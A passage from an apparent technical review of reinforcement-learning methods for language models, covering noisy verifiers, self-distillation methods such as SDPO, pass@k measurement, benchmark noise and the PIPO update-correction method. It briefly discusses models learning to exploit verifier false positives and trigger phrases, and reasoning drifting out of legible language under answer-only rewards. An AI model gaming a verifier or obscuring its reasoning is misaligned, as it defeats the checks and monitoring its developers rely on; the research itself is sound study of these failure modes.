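These weights are the measured reward minus a constant, 1 − FN. Subtracting any constant leaves the average update unchanged, so under random errors the direction would be right even with a bad estimate of FN, or with no correction at all. The backward correction only rescales the update as well, and Egashira and colleagues describe the approach as effectively a change in learning rate. GRPO's normalisation would cancel either correction, so Cai and colleagues replace the normalised advantages with the corrected values. Some of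 the benefit may therefore come from dropping the group mean and standard deviation.

Cai and colleagues estimate false negatives during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected responses. This check cannot detect false positives because it covers only rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

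The forward correction also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys. With half the keys wrong, it did about as well as ordinary GRPO, even though it used the true error rates. An average rate can't help because the formula treats all questions alike, while the signal is correct for some and reversed for others. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against errors that the model can learn to trigger. The assumption of fixed error rates fails in that case too.

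### Using the verifier only where it is reliable

A developer who can use a perfect verifier for some of the steps doesn't need to estimate error rates. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

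Public tests can accept wrong programs, but they reject only programs that are wrong. Xu and colleagues' method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization, therefore lowers the probability of rejected responses and never directly rewards accepted ones. It weakens this penalty once a response has become less likely than under the original model. It also scales the penalty by the share of the group that passed, and skips groups in which every response failed.

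Across five benchmarks, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts from 46.9% to 52.9%, while GRPO reached 48.9%. The advantage was similar for an 8-billion-parameter model. These scores don't establish a gain in expected reward, which depends on single attempts. The method also needs a verifier whose rejections are trustworthy, so it suits public tests better than rule-based answer checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. And it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit false positives, because some of the probability taken from rejected responses can go to incorrect responses that pass.

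## Is detailed feedback a safer guide than a single reward?

In self-distillation, detailed feedback often speeds up learning, but it isn't a safer guide than a single reward. The update moves the model towards what it would write if it could see the feedback, which can lower its expected reward when it answers without that feedback. Self-distillation has worked well on programming and science questions, but it has repeatedly made models worse at mathematics.

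### How SDPO works

Hübotter and colleagues call their version of self-distillation Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model responds, re-scores its own response as the self-teacher, and then learns to bring its ordinary predictions closer to those scores. The self-teacher's prompt includes an instruction to solve the question correctly and, if another response in the group succeeded, that response as a sample solution.

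The loss, which the update tries to reduce, is

L = E[ Σ_t Σ_a π_θ(a | s_t) · log( π_θ(a | s_t) / π_T(a | s_t, f) ) ], with responses drawn from π_θ

Here s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before position t, f is the feedback, and π_T is the self-teacher, which the update treats as fixed. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of predictions agree. Reducing it adjusts the probability of each possible next token a according to the self-distillation advantage A(a), the token's log-probability with the feedback in view minus its log-probability without it. SDPO computes A(a) for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, including those the model didn't choose.

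The reward only determines which responses can serve as sample solutions, and doesn't appear in the loss. A verifier's false positive can therefore make a wrong solution part of the target. But a group in which every response fails can still produce a useful signal if there are error messages to learn from.

In the main test, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming questions from LiveCodeBench. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many responses. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct response from the same group, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO still beat GRPO on programming when the researchers replaced each token's advantage with the average for its response, so part of the gain comes from the information in the feedback and the rest from its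 token-by-token detail.

The advantage is smaller or absent in other tests. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.3% for SDPO and 45.6% for GRPO with the same model and programming benchmark. On science questions, SDPO did slightly better than GRPO with Qwen3-8B, but with the 1.7-billion-parameter version it scored 66.3% and GRPO scored 69.8%. Hübotter and colleagues also found SDPO worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, probably because small models are less able to use feedback in a prompt.

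### Why matching the self-teacher can lower expected reward

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are "inherently biased" as a guide to expected reward. The self-teacher has information that the model won't have when it is used, so the best next token for the self-teacher may be a poor choice for the model.

An invented example shows how this can do harm. Suppose that, partway through a problem, a model writes "let me check" with probability 0.20. With the answer in view, the probability falls to 0.05, because there is little left to check. Treating the phrase as a single token, its advantage is

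ln(0.05/0.20) ≈ −1.39

so the update discourages checking. Now suppose that the model succeeds 80% of the time if it checks and 60% if it doesn't. Its expected reward is 0.64, and the exact advantage of checking is +0.16. If training matches the self-teacher perfectly and cuts the probability of checking to 0.05, the loss at this point falls to zero, but expected reward falls to 0.61.

The model often can't match the self-teacher anyway. Suppose half of the sample solutions to the divisibility prompt use 33 + 20 − 6 and the other half use 33 + 14. With one of them in view, the self-teacher gives that method a probability of 0.9. Without it, the model can't know which method to favour, so the best it can do is split its probability evenly. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove a general version of this for a loss that swaps the two distributions in the KL divergence:

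loss = distance from the self-teacher's average prediction + information about f in the next token

Training can reduce only the first term. In the example, the second term stays at about 0.37 however long training continues. Each sample solution still pulls the model towards its own method. These pulls cancel on average, but they add noise to every update.

Even a self-teacher that always succeeds can fail to improve the model. *PAST* (2026) constructs a task in which the model writes a string of zeros and ones and succeeds only if all the digits are the same. The model picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. *PAST* gives the self-teacher the last digit of the model's response and has it repeat that digit throughout, which always succeeds. But the last digit is equally likely to be zero or one, whatever the earlier digits are. The average target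 is therefore the model's original 50–50 choice, and the average update is zero.

Real self-teachers also depend heavily on the extra information they are given. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model continue from partial solutions that had led to failure. The model recovered in 37% of cases on its own and in 77% when it was shown a reference solution. It recovered in only 32% when shown an unrelated solution, so the benefit came from the content of the reference and not from the longer prompt.

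### Evidence from mathematics

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found an effect much like the one in the checking example. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems and counted ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Without help, the model solved 30% of the problems and used 182.5 of these words per response. When shown a full solution, it solved 98% and used 8.8 per response, and its responses were about a seventh as long.

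They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Training on responses written without help changed its scores only slightly. Training on those written with a solution in view lowered its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 54.8% to 20.2%, and on the easier MATH-500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. Since every training response was correct, the drop must have come from the kind of reasoning they contained.

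SDPO updates on the model's own responses did similar harm. With full solutions as feedback, performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Using only the final write-up of each solution, without the reasoning, reduced the damage, but the model still scored lower than before training.

To test whether the loss of these words caused the decline, the researchers trained with GRPO but gave the ten words a negative advantage even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This supports their explanation, but penalising common words in correct responses could also lower accuracy for other reasons.

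SDPO's success in other subjects may depend on how similar the training and test questions are. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions used by Hübotter and colleagues come in six main types, which appear in both the training and test sets. The programming test used the same 131 questions for training and evaluation, with some test cases held back. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter responses. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On new competition problems, the model did worse after SDPO than before training, and its scores fell most with the smaller training sets.

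Li and colleagues also saw SDPO collapse in mathematics and on a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. To address this, they trained the self-teacher to use feedback better. This raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on science questions from 74.4% to 77.2%, but in mathematics and on the base model it only delayed the collapse, and GRPO remained the best method.

A model can also start to refer to feedback that isn't there. Yang and colleagues used self-distillation to train a model that handles text and images. Its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while its responses increasingly mentioned a "reference solution" that was not in the prompt. The researchers attribute this to the noise from individual sample solutions, which matters more as the useful part of the update shrinks. A simpler cause may be that a self-teacher shown any reference solution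 is likely to give phrases like "the reference solution says" a higher probability, which averaging over solutions would not prevent.

### Feedback that follows the model's own steps

A correct response can differ from the reference solution in method, notation and wording, and SDPO treats all of these differences as errors. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared feedback based on a reference solution with a critique that follows the model's own reasoning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems. A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution. It copied Qwen's correct steps word for word and corrected the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.

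| Training signal | Average accuracy on 30 test problems |
|---|---|
| Single reward (GRPO) | 19.72% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% |
| Critique of the model's own steps | 35.83% |

The critique scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than the reference solution. In the examples examined, the reference solution produced negative advantages almost throughout, even for a fully correct response, while the critique produced positive advantages for correct steps and a sharp drop after an error. When the critique said that a step was correct without copying it, the widespread negative advantages returned.

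The explanation is convincing, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 5.27 points amount to fewer than two of the 30 problems, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* warns that scores on a 30-question benchmark can differ by up to 15 points between two random seeds. Kara and Ersoy reduced this noise by averaging 12 responses per problem, but averaging doesn't make the 30 problems more representative. The comparison with GRPO also includes the benefit of a much larger model's help.

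Giving the self-teacher more information doesn't always help. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming tests, combining error messages with sample solutions gave 48.3% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for error messages alone and 42.6% for solutions alone. Adding the model's whole original attempt lowered accuracy to 44.5% and made its responses less varied, probably because the self-teacher then tended to repeat the attempt, including its mistakes.

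### Separating useful credit from side effects

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, derive what the token advantages measure. If the predictions with and without feedback come from one consistent probability model, the advantages in a response y to prompt q add up to

log P(f | q, y) − log P(f | q)

The formula measures how much the response helps to predict the feedback, which isn't the same as how good the response is. The two agree when the feedback is "correct", but taken literally, the formula would also favour a mistake that caused an error message, because the mistake makes that message more likely. SDPO's instruction to solve the question correctly should counteract this, but then the formula is only an approximation.

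Tokens that have little to do with the question can also receive credit. In one programming example, "import" and a stock opening phrase received about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. To correct for this, Shen and colleagues' method, CREDIT, has the self-teacher also score the same response and feedback with a different question. It then subtracts a tenth of the resulting log-probability from each advantage. In tests with Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on programming, science and tool use, CREDIT had the best overall results. It helped most where SDPO was weak and made little difference where SDPO already did well.

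Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, remove side effects by comparing two self-teachers, one with a correct solution in view and one with an incorrect solution:

A(a) = ½ · log( π_T(a | correct solution) / π_T(a | incorrect solution) )

If seeing either solution makes the model more confident, much of that effect cancels when the two are compared. In the checking example, suppose "let me check" has a probability of 0.05 with a correct solution in view and 0.06 with an incorrect one. The phrase's advantage is then −0.09 instead of −1.39.

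When Qwen3-4B was trained on difficult mathematics problems with only the correct solution in view, training accuracy rose but results on six other benchmarks stayed flat. Training it only to move away from the incorrect solution made responses grow until they hit the length limit, and accuracy collapsed. Combining the two signals steadily raised both training and benchmark accuracy. But the combined method needs a correct and an incorrect solution for each prompt, and these runs skipped groups that lacked either.

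Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, limit the target to what the feedback changes. They compare the teacher's predictions before and after it receives the feedback, and give each token a score d between −1 and 1. If the token's probability falls, d is the fraction lost, as a negative number. If it rises, d is the gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible. The target is then

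target(a) ∝ π_θ(a | s_t) · exp(β · d(a))

where β sets the strength. If the feedback changes nothing, the target is the model's current prediction, so habits of the teacher that have nothing to do with the feedback don't carry over. But this does not solve the checking problem, because the feedback itself makes checking less likely. A fall from 0.20 to 0.05 still gets a score of −0.75.

The method reached 50.2% in chemistry and 66.9% in physics with written feedback from a language model judge, compared with 35.9% and 54.9% for SDPO. The gains in biology and materials science were under one point. The method also trains on responses that the teacher generates, so the new target may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test, training on tool use improved that skill but left science scores below the untrained model's at every strength tried.

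Yang and colleagues use the reward to set the direction of each token's update and the self-teacher only to set its size. If a response that includes "let me check" succeeds, the update encourages checking, though perhaps only weakly. Across five benchmarks that combine text and images, this method raised average accuracy by 4.69 points over the original model, and 200 steps of it gave better results than 400 steps of GRPO. The average update can still differ from the true gradient, because resizing each token's update changes their sum. Wang and colleagues instead add PIPO to SDPO, so that later rewards can strengthen or weaken an update.

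### Correcting for responses written with help

Feedback can also guide an update without biasing it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model write a first response, receive a critique and write a revised response y. The algorithm then trains the model to produce good revisions without the critique. Because the model wrote them with help, each revision needs a weight:

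W(y) = π_θ(y | q) / π_θ(y | q, first response, critique)

Suppose there is one correct and one incorrect response, and the critique raises the chance of the correct one from 0.2 to 0.8. A correct revision then has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The average weighted reward is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is the model's expected reward without the critique. In general, the gradient of this weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward without the critique, as long as the critique doesn't rule out any response the model could otherwise produce.

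The weights add variance because the weight of a long response is the product of a probability ratio for every token, so small differences multiply. Suppose each token is a choice between two options, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 without the critique and 0.5 each with it. The average squared weight is 1.04 for one token, but about 50 for 100 tokens and about 10^17 for 1,000. By a standard approximation, a batch of 1,024 weighted responses with 100 tokens each would give an estimate only about as precise as one from 20 unweighted responses.

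Song and colleagues compared full weights, clipped weights and no weights. Training without weights was the most stable and gave the best final performance, so their final algorithm omits them, even though this makes the estimate biased. Unlike SDPO, it keeps the reward. Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first responses, so a failed revision becomes less likely. If the baseline were the revisions' own average, a group in which every revision succeeded would provide no signal, even if the first responses had failed.

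This method beat ordinary GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Simply rewarding the model for both responses improved the revisions but barely improved the first responses, so learning to use feedback did little to help the model answer without it.

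## How can one tell that an update helped?

Developers usually can't tell whether a single update helped. A typical update raises the success rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the average reward of one batch has a margin of error many times larger. Developers can measure progress over 20 or more updates, but they first have to decide what should improve, because the common measures can move in opposite directions.

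### Choosing a measure

Developers can track the average reward on training prompts, which requires no extra computation, or accuracy on held-out prompts, which the model never trains on. They can also track pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts at a prompt. For a prompt with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so pass@1 is p.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. After the fifth epoch, the measures diverged:

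| Measure | After 5 epochs | After 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on training problems | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| Pass@1 on MATH-500 (held out) | about 72% | about 72% |
| Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Pass@256 on the same two benchmarks | 75.2% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, training reward rose, held-out accuracy barely improved, and pass@256 fell. Those updates raised J if J is averaged over the training prompts. But developers normally care about prompts the model hasn't seen, and held-out accuracy is the better estimate of J when J is averaged over those.

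Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k on the same prompts. Suppose a model solves one prompt 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training moves these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1, which here equals expected reward, rises from 0.26 to 0.45, so by that standard the training helped. But average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.5, because 256 attempts at the harder prompt would almost always have included a correct one before training.

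Pass@1 is the right measure for a model that gives each user one answer. Pass@k suits uses where a reliable checker can pick from several attempts, such as programming with thorough tests. k should match the number of attempts the developer can run for each problem.

Estimating pass@k takes some care. Putting a measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a figure on average, because the curve bends downwards. Evaluators usually generate n responses, with n at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate what share of all possible selections of k responses would include a correct one:

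pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

### What a fall in pass@k means

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) declined. They concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already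 reach but adds no new reasoning ability.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question, with up to thousands of attempts at each. ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model trained with a long run of reinforcement learning, solved 48 questions that its starting model missed, and missed 175 that its starting model solved. Chance would cause some changes, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may miss it in a given test. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and 175 losses out of 223 changes is more than eight standard deviations from half. Other cases are less clear, such as Nemotron-1-7B, which lost 9 mathematics questions and gained 5. That difference could easily be luck.

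Wu and colleagues' data also show that pass@k at a very large k can reveal little about usefulness. On a hard graph-colouring task, a ProRL model answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both reached 100%, so pass@2048 shows no improvement.

Chen and colleagues dispute the conclusion about new abilities. If one response in eight is correct, the estimated success rate of 1/8 implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further updates on that problem can't raise it, but they can still narrow the model's range of solutions. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new problems. In their runs, the updated model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the original had solved. When they updated only on problems with no correct response in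 the group, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

One success in eight responses is less informative than their argument assumes. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time gets at least one of eight responses right about 1.6% of the time, and its chance of at least one success in 256 responses (pass@256) is only 40%. Updates on such a problem could still raise pass@256 considerably.

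Another objection is that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a correct answer only if an 8-billion-parameter judge model also accepted its reasoning. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model did better after reinforcement learning than before at every k up to 1,024.

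However, lucky guesses probably don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' result. They read the responses to 25 GSM8K problems that the original model rarely solved and, for 24 of the problems, found at least one response with correct reasoning. A judge's mistakes also accumulate over many attempts. If 100 responses reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of such responses, it will accept at least one of the 100 87% of the time.

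*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that reinforcement learning makes existing steps more reliable, and that this lets a model solve long problems. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves it about once in 70,000 attempts, but at 95% per step it succeeds about once in 13. Training can therefore make a practically unsolvable problem solvable without teaching the model a new kind of step.

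Studies of the models' internals also give mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that are undetectable early in training but clearly present by the end. An update can raise J with or without such internal changes, because J counts correct responses regardless of how the model produces them.

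### Gains that hide a loss, and gains from learning to stop

A policy can earn more reward while its reasoning becomes harder to read. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that a reward for final answers alone does not limit how far the reasoning can drift from human language. They also trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on GSM8K, using reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. Three other models then tried to predict each response's final answer from part of its reasoning, without seeing the question.

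The Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Sullivan and Koller suggest that reinforcement learning mostly brought out an ability Qwen already had, while the other two had to learn new behaviour. Three small models are weak evidence for that explanation, and the experiment compares two kinds of training instead of measuring how legibility changed from the start of training. Still, a developer who wants to monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't rely on the reward to keep that reasoning legible and has to measure legibility separately.

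The same experiment shows how much a score can depend on the scoring rule. The untrained Qwen model often answered the question and then went on to make up and answer new ones. The program scored only the last answer, which was right 20% of the time. In another 41% of cases, the first answer had been right. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 79%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain may have come from learning to stop after the first answer.

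### The margin of error of one batch

Suppose the developer has settled on the success rate, J. A batch has B prompts with G independent responses each, and success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of τ. For a prompt with success rate p, the average of G responses has variance p(1 − p)/G. Across prompts, p² averages J² + τ², so p(1 − p) averages J(1 − J) − τ². Adding the variation between prompts gives

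variance of the batch average = τ²/B + (J(1 − J) − τ²)/(B·G)

The first term is noise from prompts and the second is noise from responses, as in Gong and colleagues' formula for the gradient error. With 128 prompts, 8 responses each, J = 0.5 and an assumed τ of 0.3, the variance is (0.09 + 0.02)/128, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. The choice of prompts accounts for 82% of the variance, so even unlimited responses per prompt would only reduce the standard error to about 2.7 points.

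The gain from one update is far smaller. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 58.2% to 79.3%. Training ran for three epochs of about 7,500 problems in batches of 128, or about 176 updates. If J also rose by 21 percentage points (0.21), the average gain per update was about 0.0012.

The difference between two successive batch averages has a standard error of about 0.041, because both averages are noisy. As a result, after a typical helpful update, the next batch scores higher than the previous one only about 51% of the time. PIPO reduces part of this noise by comparing each batch with the average of several earlier ones.

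### How many samples would be enough?

Suppose a developer wants a test that reports a false improvement only 5% of the time when an update has no effect, and detects a real one 80% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, each policy must respond to

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · V / δ²

prompts, where δ is the gain to detect and V/n is the variance of the difference between the two policies' averages.

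If the policies respond to separate prompts, V = 2 × (0.09 + 0.02) = 0.22. One policy may simply get an easier set. If they respond to the same prompts, and the update raises every prompt's success rate equally, each prompt's difficulty cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Only the response noise remains, so V = 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. With 8 responses per prompt, the required numbers are:

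| Gain to detect | Separate prompts, per policy | Shared prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One update (0.0012) | about 940,000 | about 170,000 |
| 20 updates (0.024) | about 2,400 | about 430 |

The number of prompts needed, n, is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, δ, so detecting a gain 20 times as large takes only 1/400 as many prompts. Checking one update on shared prompts would take about 1.4 million responses from each policy. Together, that is 15 times as many responses as the whole training run generated. Any rule for accepting or rejecting individual updates has the same problem.

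The figures assume that the verifier makes no mistakes and that each update contributes equally to the run's gain, although early updates often gain more than later ones. The spread of 0.3 is also a guess. If it is 0.4 instead, the numbers for one update become about 1.5 million on separate prompts and 97,000 on shared ones.

The assumption of equal gains on all prompts matters most for shared prompts. If the gains over 20 updates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.1, V rises from 0.04 to 0.05 and the required number of prompts rises from 430 to about 540. Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't reduce this extra variation, which averages out only over more prompts.

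Ordinary training allows one comparison on shared prompts, because each epoch repeats the same problems. With 7,500 problems and equal gains, the difference in average reward between one epoch and the next has a standard error of about 0.002, and the expected gain is 0.07. The comparison can therefore easily show that about 59 updates, taken together, helped. But it covers only training prompts, and Chen and colleagues saw the success rate on training prompts keep rising for 15 epochs after held-out accuracy had levelled off.

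### Small benchmarks and random seeds

Many published comparisons use far fewer prompts. The AIME competition sets have 30 problems each. Under the same assumptions, with 8 responses per problem from each model, the test needs a gain of about 9 percentage points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, about 2.2 points is enough.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and up to 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper calls this variation a standard deviation, but with one independent response per problem, the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed about 9 points. The larger figures are probably ranges from the lowest score to the highest.

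They recommend averaging at least 10 evaluation runs. Even then, if accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 across problems, the choice of 30 problems alone gives a standard error of 5.5 points when estimating accuracy on similar problems. Scores also varied by up to 15 points with temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, and one model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Both policies therefore need the same evaluation settings and preferably the same hardware.

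Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published models under common conditions. They found that reinforcement learning had produced little or no statistically significant gain in small models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and stronger gains in models without that training. The first result is a good reason to distrust the larger improvements originally reported, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning had no effect, since a gain of a few points can easily go undetected on benchmarks of 30 or 40 problems.

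Repeating an evaluation measures one trained model more precisely, but researchers also have to repeat the training to find out whether a training method works. In Sullivan and Koller's five reinforcement-learning runs with Llama, accuracy averaged 23% with a standard deviation of 4 points, so comparing two single runs could mislead by several points. For Qwen, the standard deviation was only 1 point.

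*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed altered a 35-billion-parameter model's scores more than any change it tested to the data or training recipe. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and the fine-tuning result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But the length and language of the model's reasoning barely changed between seeds, so measuring some properties may take far fewer runs than measuring accuracy.

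### Choosing the best checkpoint

Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and often keep the one with the best score. Sullivan and Koller, for example, chose the checkpoint from each run that scored highest on 128 withheld problems. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but the winning score will on average overestimate the checkpoint's ability, because a checkpoint can win partly through luck.

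Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good on every prompt, and a developer scores each on the same 128 prompts with 8 responses per prompt. Response noise gives each score a standard error of 1.25 percentage points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 2.3 percentage points, above the true value, which is about as much as 20 real updates gain. With one response per prompt, the excess is 6.6 points.

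Scoring the winner again with new responses removes this error, but the winner may also suit those 128 prompts by chance. Suppose the checkpoints are equally good over all prompts, but their success rates on any one prompt differ with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner is then about 1.7 points better on the validation prompts than on prompts in general, even if the developer generates unlimited responses.

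Each time a developer uses the same validation set for another decision, such as what learning rate to use or when to stop training, they may choose something that only suits the quirks of that set. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning scored much lower on the newer AIME 2025 problems, and they suspect this kind of overfitting to older tests. Harder problems could also explain some of the drop. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by setting aside prompts that are not used for any decision, then using them once to compare the chosen checkpoint with the original model.

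## Can later rewards be used to correct the last update?

Later rewards can reveal an update that did serious damage, but they contain almost no information about a typical one. Wang and colleagues' method, PIPO, uses later rewards to correct the last update, and it raised scores in most of their experiments. However, PIPO also trains more on each batch, and their experiments don't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra training.

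### An objective that reduces to the final score

Wang and colleagues start from a new training objective, which is to maximise the sum of ΔJ over all the updates in a run. If θ_0 is the starting policy and θ_T the final one, the sum is

[J(θ_1) − J(θ_0)] + [J(θ_2) − J(θ_1)] + … + [J(θ_T) − J(θ_{T−1})] = J(θ_T) − J(θ_0)

The expected reward of each intermediate policy is added once and subtracted once, so the sum equals the final policy's expected reward minus the starting policy's. The starting policy is fixed, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising the final expected reward. Wang and colleagues prove this to show that their objective doesn't change the goal of training.

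For the same reason, the objective adds nothing to that goal. A run in which J goes from 0.30 to 0.35, falls to 0.20 and ends at 0.50 has the same total change, 0.20, as one that climbs steadily from 0.30 to 0.50. The sum doesn't favour steady progress or penalise a harmful update that later ones offset. The proposal to estimate ΔJ during training and act on the estimate is new.

### How PIPO works

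PIPO adds a second update to each turn of the training cycle:

1. The current policy responds to a new batch of prompts, the verifier scores the responses, and PIPO calculates the average reward μ.
2. PIPO compares μ with the mean of the last eight batch averages, μ_past, and divides the difference by their standard deviation, σ_past. The result is ξ = (μ − μ_past) / σ_past.
3. If ξ is negative, PIPO multiplies it by 0.1.
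4. PIPO multiplies the previous batch's advantages by this number and updates the policy on that batch again, with PPO's clipped objective.
5. The base algorithm, such as GRPO, takes its ordinary step on the new batch.

The first eight batches only build up the history, so the feedback starts with the ninth.

Suppose the last eight averages were 0.48, 0.52, 0.49, 0.53, 0.50, 0.47, 0.51 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The previous batch included the divisibility prompt, with two correct responses out of eight. For GRPO and related methods, PIPO first rescales each group's advantages so that their absolute values add up to the group size. This changes the correct responses' advantages from +1.73 to +2 and the incorrect ones' from −0.58 to −0.67.

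If the new batch averages 0.53, ξ is +1.5. The second update uses +3 for each correct response and −1 for each incorrect one, so it pushes in the same direction as the first. If the new batch averages 0.47, ξ is −1.5, which PIPO reduces to −0.15. The second update then uses −0.3 for each correct response and +0.1 for each incorrect one, which makes the right answer, 47, slightly less likely and the wrong answer, 53, slightly more likely, because the first update as a whole seemed to do harm.

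PIPO can't avoid this, because it has only one number for all 1,024 responses in the batch. An earlier version of the paper proves that, for small steps, the two updates on a batch amount to the original step rescaled. PIPO can therefore lengthen, shorten or reverse an update, but it can't remove only the harmful part.

Between one batch and the next, the policy also goes through a second update on an older batch, but PIPO attributes the whole change in score to the ordinary update on the current batch.

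### What the experiments found

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on the MATH problems. They added PIPO to GRPO, to DAPO and to Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO that clips one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Base algorithm | 4B model | 4B with PIPO | 8B model | 8B with PIPO |
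|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9% | 46.1% | 48.0% | 48.9% |
| GSPO | 44.5% | 45.8% | 48.7% | 51.5% |
| DAPO | 46.4% | 49.2% | 52.6% | 54.8% |

PIPO did better in all six comparisons. If it made no difference, six wins out of six would happen by chance about one time in 64. Scores on the three largest benchmarks also improved in every comparison. The 4-billion-parameter models' scores with eight attempts per problem rose too, for example from 57.0% to 59.3% with GRPO, so PIPO doesn't seem to raise single-attempt accuracy by making the answers less varied.

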